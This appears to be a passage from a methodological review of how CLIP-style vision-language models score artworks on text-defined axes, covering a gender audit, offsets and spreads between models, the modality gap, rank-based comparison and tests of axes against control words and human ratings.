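It is also debatable whether a study of gender should control for medium. Academies and guilds kept women out of some kinds of work, so a model that rates textiles below oil paintings puts women at a disadvantage. The estimate without controls includes this disadvantage, while the estimate with controls shows the difference that remains between men and women working in the same medium. It makes sense to report both, as Singh and colleagues do, and their two estimates barely differ.

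A small or noisy study can miss a real difference, so a p-value of 0.18 doesn't show that men and women score the same. Singh and colleagues therefore added equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin the researcher sets. For both models, the data ruled out differences larger than 0.25 standard deviations, but not differences larger than 0.20 (p = 0.071 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.052 for OpenCLIP). A small difference in averages may not matter for some uses, but in a search that shows only the top 20 of thousands of works, it can noticeably change who appears.

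### Why no difference isn't proof of fairness

Medium, century, aspect ratio and gender together explain less than 2% of the variation in scores. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the phrases are an insensitive measure. Such a measure would also miss gender differences, so they don't conclude that the models are fair.

Their reasoning is plausible, but they go too far in calling the other 98% a "noise floor". The models are deterministic, so the remaining variation must come from something in the images, such as subject or composition. Medium made no significant difference, which is better evidence that the scale is insensitive. One of the six value phrases is "a decorative craft object", so a sensitive scale should separate textiles from oil paintings at least a little.

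Part of the bluntness may come from the formula. Suppose a painting has a cosine of 0.22 with the masterpiece phrase and 0.20 with "a minor, forgettable work of art". With only these two phrases and t = 100, the difference between their shares is 0.76. If we add "a painting", with a cosine of 0.26, it gets about 98% of the total, and the difference between the original two phrases shrinks to 0.016. The axis score is 0.02 in both cases.

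A work's score depends heavily on how well a neutral phrase fits it, which has little to do with value. This could explain why the averages for OpenAI's CLIP are within 0.04 of zero on all three pairs, and why most works score near the middle while a few score far from it. Recalculating the audit with plain axis scores would show whether the models are as insensitive as they seem.

The phrase "an amateur painting" contains the word "painting", which could pull every painting towards the low end. The influence pair contrasts importance with craft, but a tapestry can be both influential and decorative.

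### The 618 works left out

The makers of 41% of the 1,500 works have no gender label. Some of these works are anonymous, and others have makers whose names the software couldn't classify, including many non-Western names and older forms such as "Johannes". Women often worked in family workshops, where their work was left unsigned or carried a man's name. A work enters the audit only if its maker was important enough for someone to record the name. Singh and colleagues call this the "Archival Survival Bias Paradox".

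Leaving these works out also makes the remaining ones more alike. Paintings make up 74% of the 743, so there is less variation for any factor to explain. We can't learn from an audit of mostly named painters how the models rate anonymous embroidery, where one might most expect them to undervalue women's work.

The paper's figures for the missing works are inconsistent. It counts 504 textiles, ceramics, wooden pieces and domestic items among the 618 missing works, but the category that covers textiles and decorative arts has only 115 works in the full set of 1,500. The sorting method may explain this. It assigned works to a medium by looking for words such as "canvas" and "panel", so it would count an embroidery on canvas as a painting. If that happened often, the regression didn't properly control for medium.

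The gender data look doubtful for the earliest works too. Women supposedly made 24% of the named works from the 15th century, but art historians know very few women artists from that period by name. Mistakes like this put works in the wrong group, which makes a real difference between the groups harder to find.

The 618 works whose makers' gender is unknown could still have been useful as a third group, with their scores compared to those of named works in the same medium. If anonymous textiles scored well below signed ones of similar date and quality, that would suggest the model has learned the museum's preference for named artists.

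Singh and colleagues also recommend that museums adjust scores by medium before using them in search, so that a textile is scored relative to other textiles. To do this, a museum merges small categories until each has at least 30 works, then subtracts the medium's average from each work's score and divides by the medium's standard deviation. The same adjustment would suit Boisnard's collection if it included masks from outside Africa, because each African mask would then be compared with other masks.

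## Comparing scores between models

On the political axis, SigLIP places 59.4% of Boisnard's works on the engaged side and OpenCLIP only 4%. The two models could still rank all 303 pictures in the same order, from least to most political, because zero can fall at a different point in each model's order.

### One order, three percentages

The share of works above zero depends on the offset, which is the collection's average axis score, and on the spread, which is the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, only the ratio of the two matters:

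share above zero = Φ(offset / spread)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. A ratio of 0 gives 50%. SigLIP's 59.4% corresponds to a ratio of 0.24, OpenAI CLIP's 33.3% to −0.43, and OpenCLIP's 4% to −1.75.

Suppose the three models ranked the works identically and differed only in this ratio. The 12 highest-ranked works would count as political in all three models. The next 89 would count as political in OpenAI's CLIP and SigLIP, and the 79 after that would count as political only in SigLIP. This would produce the published percentages even though all three models put the works in the same order from most to least political.

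Boisnard's lists of the ten highest and ten lowest scores allow rough estimates of the actual offsets and spreads. If the 303 scores are normally distributed, the tenth-highest and tenth-lowest should each lie about 1.86 standard deviations from the average. The midpoint between those two scores is then an estimate of the offset, and half their difference divided by 1.86 is an estimate of the spread.

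| | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the political side | 33.3% | 4% | 59.4% |
| Offset / spread, from the share | −0.43 | −1.75 | 0.24 |
| Tenth-highest score | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| Tenth-lowest score | −0.023 | −0.102 | −0.031 |
| Estimated offset | −0.005 | −0.050 | 0.005 |
| Estimated spread | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Offset / spread, from the lists | −0.47 | −1.82 | 0.24 |

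The last row doesn't use the percentages, yet it nearly matches the second row, so the normal distribution seems to be a reasonable approximation. OpenCLIP's average is about ten times as far from zero as the other two.

This shows only that offsets and spreads could have produced the published gap. The raw scores could show whether they did, and Boisnard has put the study's raw data on Zenodo, a public archive. If two models' scores on the political axis have a rank correlation close to 1, the models order the art in nearly the same way, despite the gap between their percentages.

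The largest gap in the study, 72.6 percentage points on the colonial axis, could have the same cause. That would require a ratio of 0.91 in OpenCLIP and −1.33 in SigLIP.

On the axis from canon to critique, the percentages reverse the order of the offsets. SigLIP places the most works on the side of subversion, but the published spreads imply offsets of about 0.014 for SigLIP, 0.020 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.041 for OpenCLIP. SigLIP's scores lie close together, so a small shift moves most of them past zero.

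### The gap between images and texts

The offset equals the dot product of the average image embedding, m, and the arrow from the left-hand pole to the right-hand one. It can be large because image embeddings have a lot in common, which makes m long. Suppose the cosine between two images averages 0.5 and the cosine between the two poles is 0.8. Then m has a length of about 0.7 and the arrow has a length of 0.63. If they are at right angles, the offset is zero. Widening the angle by about six degrees gives an offset of −0.05, as in OpenCLIP, and widening it by slightly more than half a degree gives −0.005, as in OpenAI's CLIP.

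Images share this component partly because they occupy a different region of the vector space from texts. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this separation the modality gap (a modality is a type of input, such as images or text). They traced it to two causes. An untrained network already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so two encoders start with separate cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart, at a distance that depends on the factor t in the loss. Changing that distance affected both the accuracy and fairness of a model's classifications.

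Researchers still disagree about the cause of the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including mismatched training pairs and too little training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experiments in which the starting positions of the encoders did not account for the gap.

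There is less doubt that the gap exists. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a flat boundary perfectly separated images from texts in all eight SigLIP models tested. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) reports almost the same distribution of cosines in SigLIP 2 as in SigLIP, with images much closer to each other than to texts, even though SigLIP 2 also learned to match images with images. Herzog and Wang consider this normal behaviour rather than a defect.

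The size of the gap varies between models. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured the distance between the average image and the average text, which would be 0 if there were no gap. For a set of captioned everyday photographs, it was 0.81 in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 0.75 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 and 1.04 in the base version of SigLIP. OpenCLIP has the smallest gap of the three but by far the largest political offset. A wide gap makes a large offset possible, but the chosen phrases determine the offset's size and direction.

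Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction in the vector space accounts for 94.4–99.9% of the gap, measured as the squared distance between the average image and the average text. They subtracted the average image's component along this direction from every image. For any given text, this changes all the images' scores by the same amount, but the amount differs between texts.

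In tests with three models and five sets of images, this correction changed the chosen label for 27% of the images. It turned 7.8% of all answers from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. The other changes were from one wrong label to another. With two poles instead of a list of labels, the correction shifts every axis score by the same constant.

The offset also reflects what is in the collection. A museum of protest posters should have a higher average on a political axis than a museum of still lifes, and m includes whatever the posters have in common. We can't tell from the offset alone how much of it comes from the posters and how much is common to all images in that model.

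### Why a small spread is not coherence

Boisnard calls SigLIP the most coherent of the three models because its average spread is the smallest. But halving all of a model's scores would halve its spread without changing the order of any two works. To interpret the spread, we need to know what counts as a large difference in each model.

A cosine of 0.10 between an image and a text is typical of a mismatch in CLIP but of a match in one large SigLIP model. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that cosines in CLIP are typically around 0.3 for matching images and texts and around 0.1 for non-matching ones. For SigLIP models, Bangachev and colleagues give average squared distances, which we can convert to cosines. In the large model, photographs have an average cosine of about 0.10 with the correct label and −0.04 with a random one.

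*CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced a method for rating image captions, rescaled the cosines of a small CLIP model to make them easier to read. The paper warns in its appendix that the rescaling applies only to that model.

The factor t is one reason for the different scales. CLIP's loss multiplies cosines by t, so a model with a larger t can tell captions apart using smaller differences in cosine. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) compared models trained with t fixed at about 14 and at 100. Matching and non-matching pairs had more similar cosines at 100. Models that learn t can end up with different values even when trained on the same data, as in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*.

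The loss also affects which cosines are comparable. Bangachev and colleagues showed that SigLIP's loss reaches its minimum only if the cosines of all matching pairs in the dataset are above a single threshold and those of all other pairs are below it. CLIP's loss allows a different threshold for each image, so one image can have higher cosines than another with almost every text. Subtracting an image's cosine with one pole from its cosine with the other removes much of this difference, but the scores are still on each model's own scale.

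The distance between the poles also affects the published scores, because they are not divided by it. If "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged" had a cosine of 0.9 in one model and 0.7 in another, the arrow between them would be 1.7 times as long in the second model. The spread of scores would also be 1.7 times as large, even if the images varied equally along both arrows. This might help explain why OpenCLIP's average spread is almost twice that of OpenAI's CLIP, and anyone with the models can check it in a few minutes.

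SigLIP's spread isn't consistently small. On the political axis, the study's main axis, the spread estimated from the lists is 0.019 for SigLIP and 0.010 for OpenAI's CLIP. If a small spread indicated coherence, OpenAI's CLIP would be the more coherent model on this axis.

### Ranks

The simplest repair is to compare ranks instead of scores. Bux and colleagues do this because, as they point out, a score of 0.2 in CLIP doesn't mean the same as 0.2 in Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Spearman's rank correlation needs only the difference d between each work's ranks in the two models. If there are no ties among the n works,

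rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation between two models' scores is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't change if you add a constant to all of one model's scores or multiply them all by a positive number.

Ranks discard the distances between works, so a gap of 0.0001 between neighbours counts as much as a gap of 0.01. The overall correlation can also hide a large change in a small group. Suppose all 15 masks rank at the bottom of the collection in one model and at the top in another, while the other 288 works stay in the same order. Each mask moves 288 places and each of the other works moves 15, which still gives a rank correlation of 0.72. Most researchers would call that fairly good agreement, even though the masks are at opposite ends of the two rankings. A study therefore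 needs to report the ranks of the groups of interest as well as the overall correlation.

A study that keeps a cut-off can compare models most fairly by taking the same number of works from each. It could compare the 12 works that OpenCLIP places on the political side with the 12 that score highest in SigLIP. The number of works on both lists would be more informative than the 59.4% and 4% figures.

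### Standardized scores and reference images

Standardizing keeps the relative distances between works. We subtract the model's average from each score and divide by the model's spread:

standardized score = (axis score − offset) / spread

By the estimates in the table, the masks' scores in OpenAI's CLIP average about 1.1 spreads below the collection's average. Masks 1 and 7 score slightly above it, but their scores are still negative, which puts them on the apolitical side. In SigLIP, the four masks in the top ten score between 1.9 and 2.5 spreads above the average.

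After standardizing, every model's average score is zero, so we can no longer tell whether one model places the whole collection closer to politics than another does. Each work's standardized score also depends on the rest of the collection, so adding 50 protest posters would change the score of every mask. A few extreme works can inflate the spread and make everything else look close to average.

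With a reference set, we can again ask how the collection as a whole scores. In each model, we score many unrelated images, such as everyday photographs, and use the average and spread of their scores to standardize the artworks' scores. If the photographs averaged −0.06 in OpenCLIP, the artworks, which average about −0.05, would score as slightly more political than ordinary pictures, even though 96% of the artworks score below zero.

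The choice of reference images affects the result. Paintings differ from snapshots in much more than politics, and the component that images share also changes from one set to another. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the gap in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 across three datasets. It helps to use at least two reference sets, such as everyday photographs and a broad sample of museum objects, and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

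Removing the modality gap from the embeddings before calculating scores can cause new problems. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) notes that a smaller gap doesn't always improve a model's performance. Sharma and Saxena removed the gap direction from the embeddings and scaled them back to length 1. The share of searches that found the right match, averaged over three measures, fell from 85% to 71%, because the rescaling stretched some embeddings more than others and changed their order. Subtracting a constant from the finished axis scores avoids this problem.

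### Differences between groups

To compare a group of works, such as the masks, with the other works, we subtract the others' average score from the group's. Both averages include the model's offset, so the subtraction removes it without a separate correction. Dividing the difference by the spread of the scores also removes the model's scale, which gives an effect size that can be compared between models.

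Singh and colleagues' audit of gender at the Metropolitan Museum shows how comparing raw score differences between models can mislead, although it uses softmax scores. Measured in standard deviations, the average lead of works by men was similar in the two models, at 0.09 in OpenAI's CLIP and 0.08 in OpenCLIP. The raw lead was about twice as large in OpenCLIP (0.0066, compared with 0.0032) because its scores were about 2.4 times as spread out.

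The paper also gives an effect size based on ranks, which extreme scores can't distort. This effect size is almost the same for both models. If we pick one work by a man and one by a woman at random, the man's work scores higher 53.1% of the time in OpenAI's CLIP and 53.6% in OpenCLIP.

A permutation test shows whether a group difference could easily arise by chance, and it doesn't require a normal distribution:

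1. Calculate the difference between the masks' average and the average of the other works.
2. Shuffle the label "mask" so that it lands on 15 random works, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

To test whether two models treat the masks differently, we can standardize each model's scores, subtract one model's score from the other's for each work, and run the same test on the differences. A low p-value wouldn't rule out confounders such as the background of the photographs.

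### Which published differences remain

Some of Boisnard's differences between models are differences in rank, which can't come from offset or spread because shifting or rescaling a model's scores doesn't change their order. The clearest example is the masks, which rank first, second, fourth and ninth on the political axis in SigLIP. In OpenAI's CLIP, 101 works score above zero and none of them is a mask, so the highest mask ranks 102nd or lower.

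Chance is an unlikely explanation too. If we picked 15 of the 303 works at random, all of them would rank below the top 101 about once in 500 tries, and at least four would reach a top ten about once in 1,400. These odds somewhat overstate the case against chance, because we noticed the pattern after seeing the scores and because the masks resemble one another.

The disagreement about Vermeer's *The Music Lesson* probably remains as well. If each model's spread on the axis from order to domination is close to its average spread, the painting is about 2.5 spreads above the collection's average in SigLIP, about 2 below it in OpenAI's CLIP, and a little over 1 below it in OpenCLIP.

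Bacon's paintings of distorted bodies also rank differently in the two models, reaching the top ten on the body axis in OpenCLIP but not in SigLIP. This is weaker evidence, because a work can miss the top ten by one place.

The gap between OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP on the political axis is weaker evidence that the models differ, because OpenCLIP has a large negative offset and their top-ten lists overlap. The colonial axis has no published lists of works, so it is unclear whether the 72.6-point gap there means the models order the art differently.

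### What t-SNE maps can support

Boisnard's t-SNE maps place each picture so that its nearest neighbours in the full vector space stay nearby where possible. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. Two pictures that are close together on the map are often similar in the model, but the size of a cluster and the distance between far-apart clusters can be misleading. The directions on the map have no fixed meaning, so a group that appears on the left of one model's map and on the right of another's hasn't necessarily moved relative to the others.

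A map made only from images has no information about the poles, so it can't show which works are closer to "political engaged". Adding the phrases as extra points wouldn't help much, because the modality gap tends to put them in a separate region. Sharma and Saxena searched mixed collections of images and texts, where the right answer was never the same type as the query. Items of the same type as the query almost always came first, and the searches scored 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

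Neighbours on a map can also be similar in ways unrelated to the research question. Herzog and Wang used OpenAI's CLIP to search photographs of cats and dogs. Searches with text scored 99.3 out of 100, but searches with another photograph scored only 87.1. They argue that two photographs of different animals can share enough other features to be justifiably close. Similarly, a Picasso may be near a mask because the two share colours or a plain background.

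Maps are still useful for finding patterns to test. If Picasso's works seem to gather around the masks, the researcher can find each work's ten nearest neighbours in the full vector space and count how many are masks. Redrawing the map with several perplexities and random starting positions would show whether the pattern depends on the settings. Boisnard also recommends checking the cosine distances directly.

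## Testing whether an axis measures what its name says

SigLIP's political top ten includes four African masks that rank far lower in OpenAI's CLIP, and offset and spread can't explain the difference. The models may have learned different associations between masks and politics, or the axis may measure something other than politics in at least one of them, such as the background of the photographs.

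Boisnard relies on differences between models to detect "emergent bias" because there is no correct political classification of a Vermeer to check their scores against. But models would also differ on an arbitrary axis, such as one from "teapot" to "Tuesday". When two models score artworks differently on a political axis, they may differ in political bias, or the axis may not measure politics in one or both of them. Comparing the scores more carefully can't tell us which.

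Agreement between models is also ambiguous, because they may all respond to the same irrelevant feature. To interpret either result, we need control axes, including some with a known answer and some that should have no answer. Ideally, we would also have human ratings.

### Six models and 4,950 grey objects

The most careful use of control axes so far comes from industrial design. Bux and colleagues wanted to know which words could label a control in design software, such as a slider that makes a chair "more elegant". They took up to 500 objects from each of ten categories in ShapeNetCore, a library of 3D models, including chairs, cars, bottles and bookshelves. They rendered each object in plain grey from eight viewpoints and averaged its eight embeddings.

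The six models were CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2, ALIGN, Qwen3-VL-Embedding and FLAVA, a model from Meta that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images and texts. For each axis and category, the researchers calculated the rank correlation for all 15 pairs of models and took the mean. This between-model agreement came out as follows:

| Type of axis | Examples | Number of word pairs | Mean agreement |
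|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | tall–short, angular–rounded | 7 | 0.44 |
| Style | elegant–messy, minimalist–ornate | 32 | 0.36 |
| Unrelated | loud–quiet, punctual–tardy | 20 | 0.14 |

The geometric axes check whether the models agree on which chairs are tall, because if they didn't, disagreement about elegance would be hard to interpret. The unrelated axes measure how much the models agree when the words have no bearing on the objects. A randomly chosen style axis had higher agreement than a randomly chosen unrelated one about 91% of the time, so most of the style words seem to pick out something the models share.

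The "unrelated" word pairs produced an agreement of 0.14, but agreement fell to −0.003 when Bux and colleagues replaced the text axes with random directions in each model's vector space. Some of the pairs may not be entirely unrelated, since a bookshelf can look crowded or empty and a car can look active or passive. A researcher who finds an agreement of 0.15 on a political axis should compare it with the 0.14 from these pairs rather than with zero.

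Two models can have an agreement of only 0.44 on geometric properties that anyone can see, even when each model correlates more strongly with the true property. If each model's scores consisted of the true property plus its own independent errors, the correlation between two models would be the product of their correlations with the property. An agreement of 0.44 would then mean that each model correlates with the property at about 0.66.

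But the shared property may not be the one in the label. The objects are 3D models, so software could measure each one's height relative to its width, but Bux and colleagues don't report comparing the "tall–short" order with such measurements. They therefore test even their control axes only by whether the models agree, and models could agree on an order that partly reflects something else, such as how slender a chair's legs are.

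They also tried other wordings, including the single adjectives mentioned earlier. The table shows the mean agreement for each:

| Wording | Geometric | Style | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite adjectives | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| One adjective | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Phrases such as "an elegant chair" | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

With full phrases, agreement rises for all three types, but the gap between style and unrelated axes stays at 0.23, the same as with two bare adjectives. Bux and colleagues attribute the rise to the word for the object, which adds a component related to the category.

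### Agreement depends on what varies

For the three style pairs used in all ten categories, mean agreement between models ranged from 0.21 for bookshelves to 0.51 for jars. On the axis from cheap to luxurious, agreement was fairly high for jars (0.47) but low for bookshelves (0.10). For cars, even the geometric axes reached only 0.28, less than the style axes (0.36). So a control axis that works for one kind of object can work poorly for another.

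Bux and colleagues found that agreement was high where the objects differed along the axis. For each category, they identified the 20 directions in which a model's embeddings of the objects varied most, and measured how closely each text axis lined up with them. This alignment correlated with agreement at 0.78 for geometric axes, 0.72 for style axes and 0.24 for unrelated ones. If all the bookshelves are about equally luxurious, the models rank them by tiny differences, and the order is mostly noise.

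Part of that noise comes from the viewpoint. To measure it, the researchers split the eight views of each object into two sets of four and compared the resulting rankings. They estimated that the full set of views had an average reliability of 0.76, where 1 would mean that the choice of viewpoints made no difference. This noise lowers the correlation between models, and the standard correction divides that correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities. For two models with a reliability of 0.76 each, a correlation of 0.36 becomes 0.36 / 0.76 = 0.47. Bookshelves still had the lowest correlation after this correction, so viewpoint noise wasn't the main reason for their low position.

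How closely two models agree on an axis depends partly on the choice of artworks. In a collection of flower paintings, political engagement hardly varies, so two models could rank the works very differently even if they would score political art similarly. In a mixed collection, the largest differences are probably between portraits and landscapes, or between paintings and objects. An axis that happens to line up with one of these differences can produce high agreement regardless of its name. One way to check for this is to recalculate agreement within a single group, such as portraits.

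Bux and colleagues warn that agreement between models does not show that the models agree with people, and they collected no human ratings. The models may share training data, linguistic habits and biases. For example, all six could score a Russolo painting as political because of captions about Futurism in their training data. That association would be real, but it wouldn't show that the models recognize political content.

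They propose using an axis for a given category if the whole 95% confidence interval of its agreement lies above the floor, treating it as provisional if the interval overlaps the floor, and leaving it out if the agreement itself is at or below the floor. A study of art could adopt this rule, but it would have to measure its own floor, because the floor of 0.14 applies to grey shapes, bare adjectives and these six models.

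It would also need different unrelated words. "Wet–dry" is irrelevant to a grey cabinet but describes the difference between a seascape and a desert. "Crowded–empty" fits a market scene, and "famous–obscure" could sort a collection by how often each work appears on the web. "Punctual–tardy" would probably work as an unrelated pair.

### Wölfflin's opposites

*WP-CLIP* comes closest to testing text axes on art against human ratings. It uses the five oppositions that Wölfflin proposed for describing style. One is linear versus painterly, which is whether figures have clear outlines or blurred edges. Another is closed versus open, which is whether the composition is complete within the frame or seems to continue beyond it.

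Jha, Chang and Elhoseiny (2021) collected the ratings for *Wölfflin’s Affective Generative Analysis for Visual Art*. They explained one opposition to survey participants, with examples, then asked them to place pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. Five people rated each picture on each opposition. The pictures were 1,000 real artworks from the 15th to the 20th century and 800 images made by generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator.

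*WP-CLIP* tested OpenAI's CLIP and CLIP-IQA without further training, and a CLIP model trained on the ratings of the 1,000 real works. The table shows each model's rank correlation with the ratings of the 800 generated images.

| Opposition | CLIP | CLIP-IQA | CLIP trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear–painterly | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| Absolute–relative clarity | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.54 |
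| Closed–open form | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Planar–recessional (flat or deep space) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Multiplicity–unity | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.30 |

With 800 images, a random order would have a correlation between about −0.07 and 0.07 with the ratings 95% of the time. All five results for untrained CLIP fall in this range. Its axis scores could still be used to rank the images from linear to painterly, but the ranking would have almost nothing to do with what people meant by those words.

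CLIP-style models may still be able to place art on such axes. The CLIP model was ViT-B/32, one of the smallest that OpenAI released, and CLIP-IQA used the even older ResNet-50. Boisnard's models are larger. The terms are also unusual or ambiguous outside art history. For example, "closed" and "open" probably describe shops more often than compositions on the web.

The test images were difficult too. For each image generator, Jha and colleagues chose 100 images because a style classifier was especially unsure about them and another 100 because they were least like any real painting in the training data. The remaining 200 were evenly split between close imitations and random images. Untrained CLIP might do better on the real works, which *WP-CLIP* used for training.

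The raters were not art historians, and Jha and colleagues published no measure of how well the raters agreed. If five people give a picture five unrelated ratings, no model can predict the average. The trained model's results show that the ratings contain some signal, but the model was trained on ratings from the same kind of people and may reproduce their misunderstandings.

*WP-CLIP* also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general-purpose model at the time, to compare pairs of generated images on the five oppositions. On linear–painterly, its answers matched the ratings for 17 of 20 pairs with a moderate difference in ratings and 18 of 20 with a large one. Gemini hadn't been trained on these ratings for the test, so it and the raters were probably responding to the same visible property. The ratings are therefore unlikely to explain CLIP's correlation of 0.05 on this opposition. On the other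 four, Gemini matched the ratings for only 9 to 11 of the 20 pairs with a moderate difference, which is what guessing would give. The problem there could be the ratings, the images or both models.

### Photographs and everyday opposites

Results are better for photographs and ordinary words. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP-IQA on five word pairs, including happy–sad, scary–peaceful and complex–simple. For each, they made 15 pairs of photographs and asked 25 people questions such as which photograph made them feel happier. CLIP-IQA matched people's answers about 80% of the time on all five.

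With 15 comparisons, 80% means 12 correct answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 52% to 96%. The similar results for all five make luck an unlikely explanation. It would help to know how the photographs were paired, because telling a very happy picture from a very sad one is much easier than telling apart two that are ranked close together.

They also compared "Good photo." and "Bad photo." with people's ratings of technical quality. On three collections of photographs, the rank correlations were 0.70, 0.61 and 0.74 for a modified ResNet-50 that can process photographs without resizing them. On the first collection, the correlation was 0.38 for the unmodified ResNet-50 and 0.42 for ViT-B/32. Studies of art generally use unmodified models, so the higher figures may not apply to them.

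The exact wording mattered even more. On the same collection, replacing "Good photo." with the template "A photo of [text]." lowered the correlation from 0.70 to 0.12. Using "high quality" and "low quality" in the original template gave 0.54. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model handles less common adjectives worse, and they found it weak on professional terms such as "rule of thirds". Wölfflin's vocabulary has the same problem, and "colonialism, domination, exoticism" also differs somewhat from the language of everyday captions.

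An axis can perform poorly because of its text prompts even when the image embeddings contain the relevant information. Wang and colleagues showed this by training only the two prompts, starting from "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", while leaving CLIP's network unchanged. This raised the correlation on the first collection from 0.70 to 0.90. The trained prompts are vectors that need not correspond to any words, so a user could not have typed them in.

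Research on art supports the same conclusion. In *Harnessing Self-Supervised Features for Art Classification* (2026), CLIP did poorly at naming style and genre from text prompts, but a simple classifier trained on its image features outperformed every other method compared. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) reports that a CLIP model trained on people's aesthetic ratings reached an average correlation of 0.71 with such ratings for art, fashion and landscapes.

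If an axis has no relation to human ratings, we can't conclude that the model has no associations with the concept, because the words that define the axis may not capture them. This distinction hardly matters for a museum's search function, though, since visitors also have to rely on words.

### Style, subject and the individual artist

When Asperti and colleagues asked CLIP to choose a style for works from the National Gallery of Art, even the best version was right only 45.7% of the time. They found that a work's subject often influenced the choice more than its style did. One Post-Impressionist painting had a cosine similarity of 0.171 with the academic style and 0.167 with its own. CLIP also defaulted to "academic" for works from several other styles, including Baroque and Romantic ones.

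They conclude that CLIP struggles with historical periods too, but their experiments don't test periods separately from subject and style.

Participants rated how well each of 953 AI-generated paintings followed its prompt, and the researchers compared the average ratings with CLIP's cosine similarities. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.44, depending on the version of CLIP, compared with about 0.7 between different people's ratings. CLIP did not penalize a picture that showed one knight when the prompt had asked for a fight between two.

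The true gap is probably larger than the measured one. CLIP was compared with an average of several people's ratings, which contains less noise than one person's ratings, so it had an easier target than a person compared with another person. But following a prompt mixes subject, style and technical quality, so we can't infer from this result how well CLIP would do on a single axis.

A model can do well on a style test partly by recognizing artists instead of movements. In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) classified 320 paintings from four 20th-century movements by looking at the five most similar paintings in each model. Accuracy was 87%, but it fell to 77% when Ashton left out other works by the same painter. It fell by 20 points for Surrealism and barely changed for Impressionism and Cubism.

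The same could happen on a political axis. Eight of the ten works that OpenAI's CLIP ranks as most political in Boisnard's collection are by Kirchner, Clark or Dix. If the model recognizes a Clark photograph by its style and associates Clark's work with politics, three high scores for Clark are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A study with human ratings should therefore also average the scores and the ratings for each artist and check whether the averages correlate. It should check whether the pictures that people rate as more political score higher than others by the same artist.

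### Three checks for a political axis

No published study appears to have tested a political axis for art against a measurable control, a set of unrelated axes and human ratings together, though the studies above each did part of this. Combining them would take little computing, and the main requirement would be the raters' time.

A researcher can test the light axis, which runs from "a dark picture" to "a bright picture", by comparing the models' scores with the measured lightness of each picture. CIELAB, a colour system that separates lightness from colour, gives each pixel a lightness from 0 for black to 100 for white. The researcher can average these values over each picture and calculate the rank correlation between the averages and the scores. Boisnard mentions CIELAB but doesn't make this comparison. A picture of a neon sign on a black wall has a low average but looks bright, so it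 makes sense to record the share of very bright pixels as well.

Changing the brightness of a single picture is an even better test, because the subject and artist stay the same and so can't explain a lower score after darkening. Wang and colleagues changed the brightness of 200 photographs, and CLIP-IQA's scores followed the changes. If a model fails this test, the code may contain a mistake, such as swapped poles, or the model may respond to "bright" in an unexpected way.

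Passing the brightness test doesn't show that the political axis works, because brightness is a much simpler property. A control based on subject matter would be a useful intermediate step. For example, an axis between "battle scenes" and "wedding scenes" should separate artworks that museum catalogues list under those subjects.

The political axis should be compared with 20 unrelated axes rather than one, because a single pair of words may happen to match something in the collection. If the political axis were no different from the unrelated ones, it would have the highest between-model agreement of all 21 only about 5% of the time. The unrelated phrases should have the same length and form as the political ones, since form alone can raise agreement.

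The researcher should also compare all 20 unrelated axes with the human ratings. If the political axis has a correlation of 0.25 with ratings of political engagement and "punctual–tardy" has one of 0.20, the result is weak evidence that the political axis measures political engagement. The researcher should run the same test on axes that have some relation to politics, such as "gloomy–cheerful" and "old–modern". If one of them predicts the ratings as well as the political axis does, the political label is hard to justify.

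Several art historians should separately rate how politically engaged each work is, without seeing any model's scores. They need a definition, because "politically engaged" could refer to what a picture shows, what the artist intended or how people used the picture. At 20 seconds per picture, each historian would need about an hour and 40 minutes to rate all 303.

The historians won't fully agree, and how much they agree determines what we can expect from a model. If r is the average correlation between two historians, the reliability of the average of k historians is

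reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.4 and five historians, this gives 0.77. Even a perfect model would then correlate with their average at only about 0.88, the square root of 0.77. A single historian would correlate with the average of the other four at about 0.54. A model that reached 0.45 would therefore be close to an individual expert, although 0.45 looks mediocre on its own.

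The number of works also limits precision. With 100 works, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.47. With all 303, the interval is 0.19 to 0.40.

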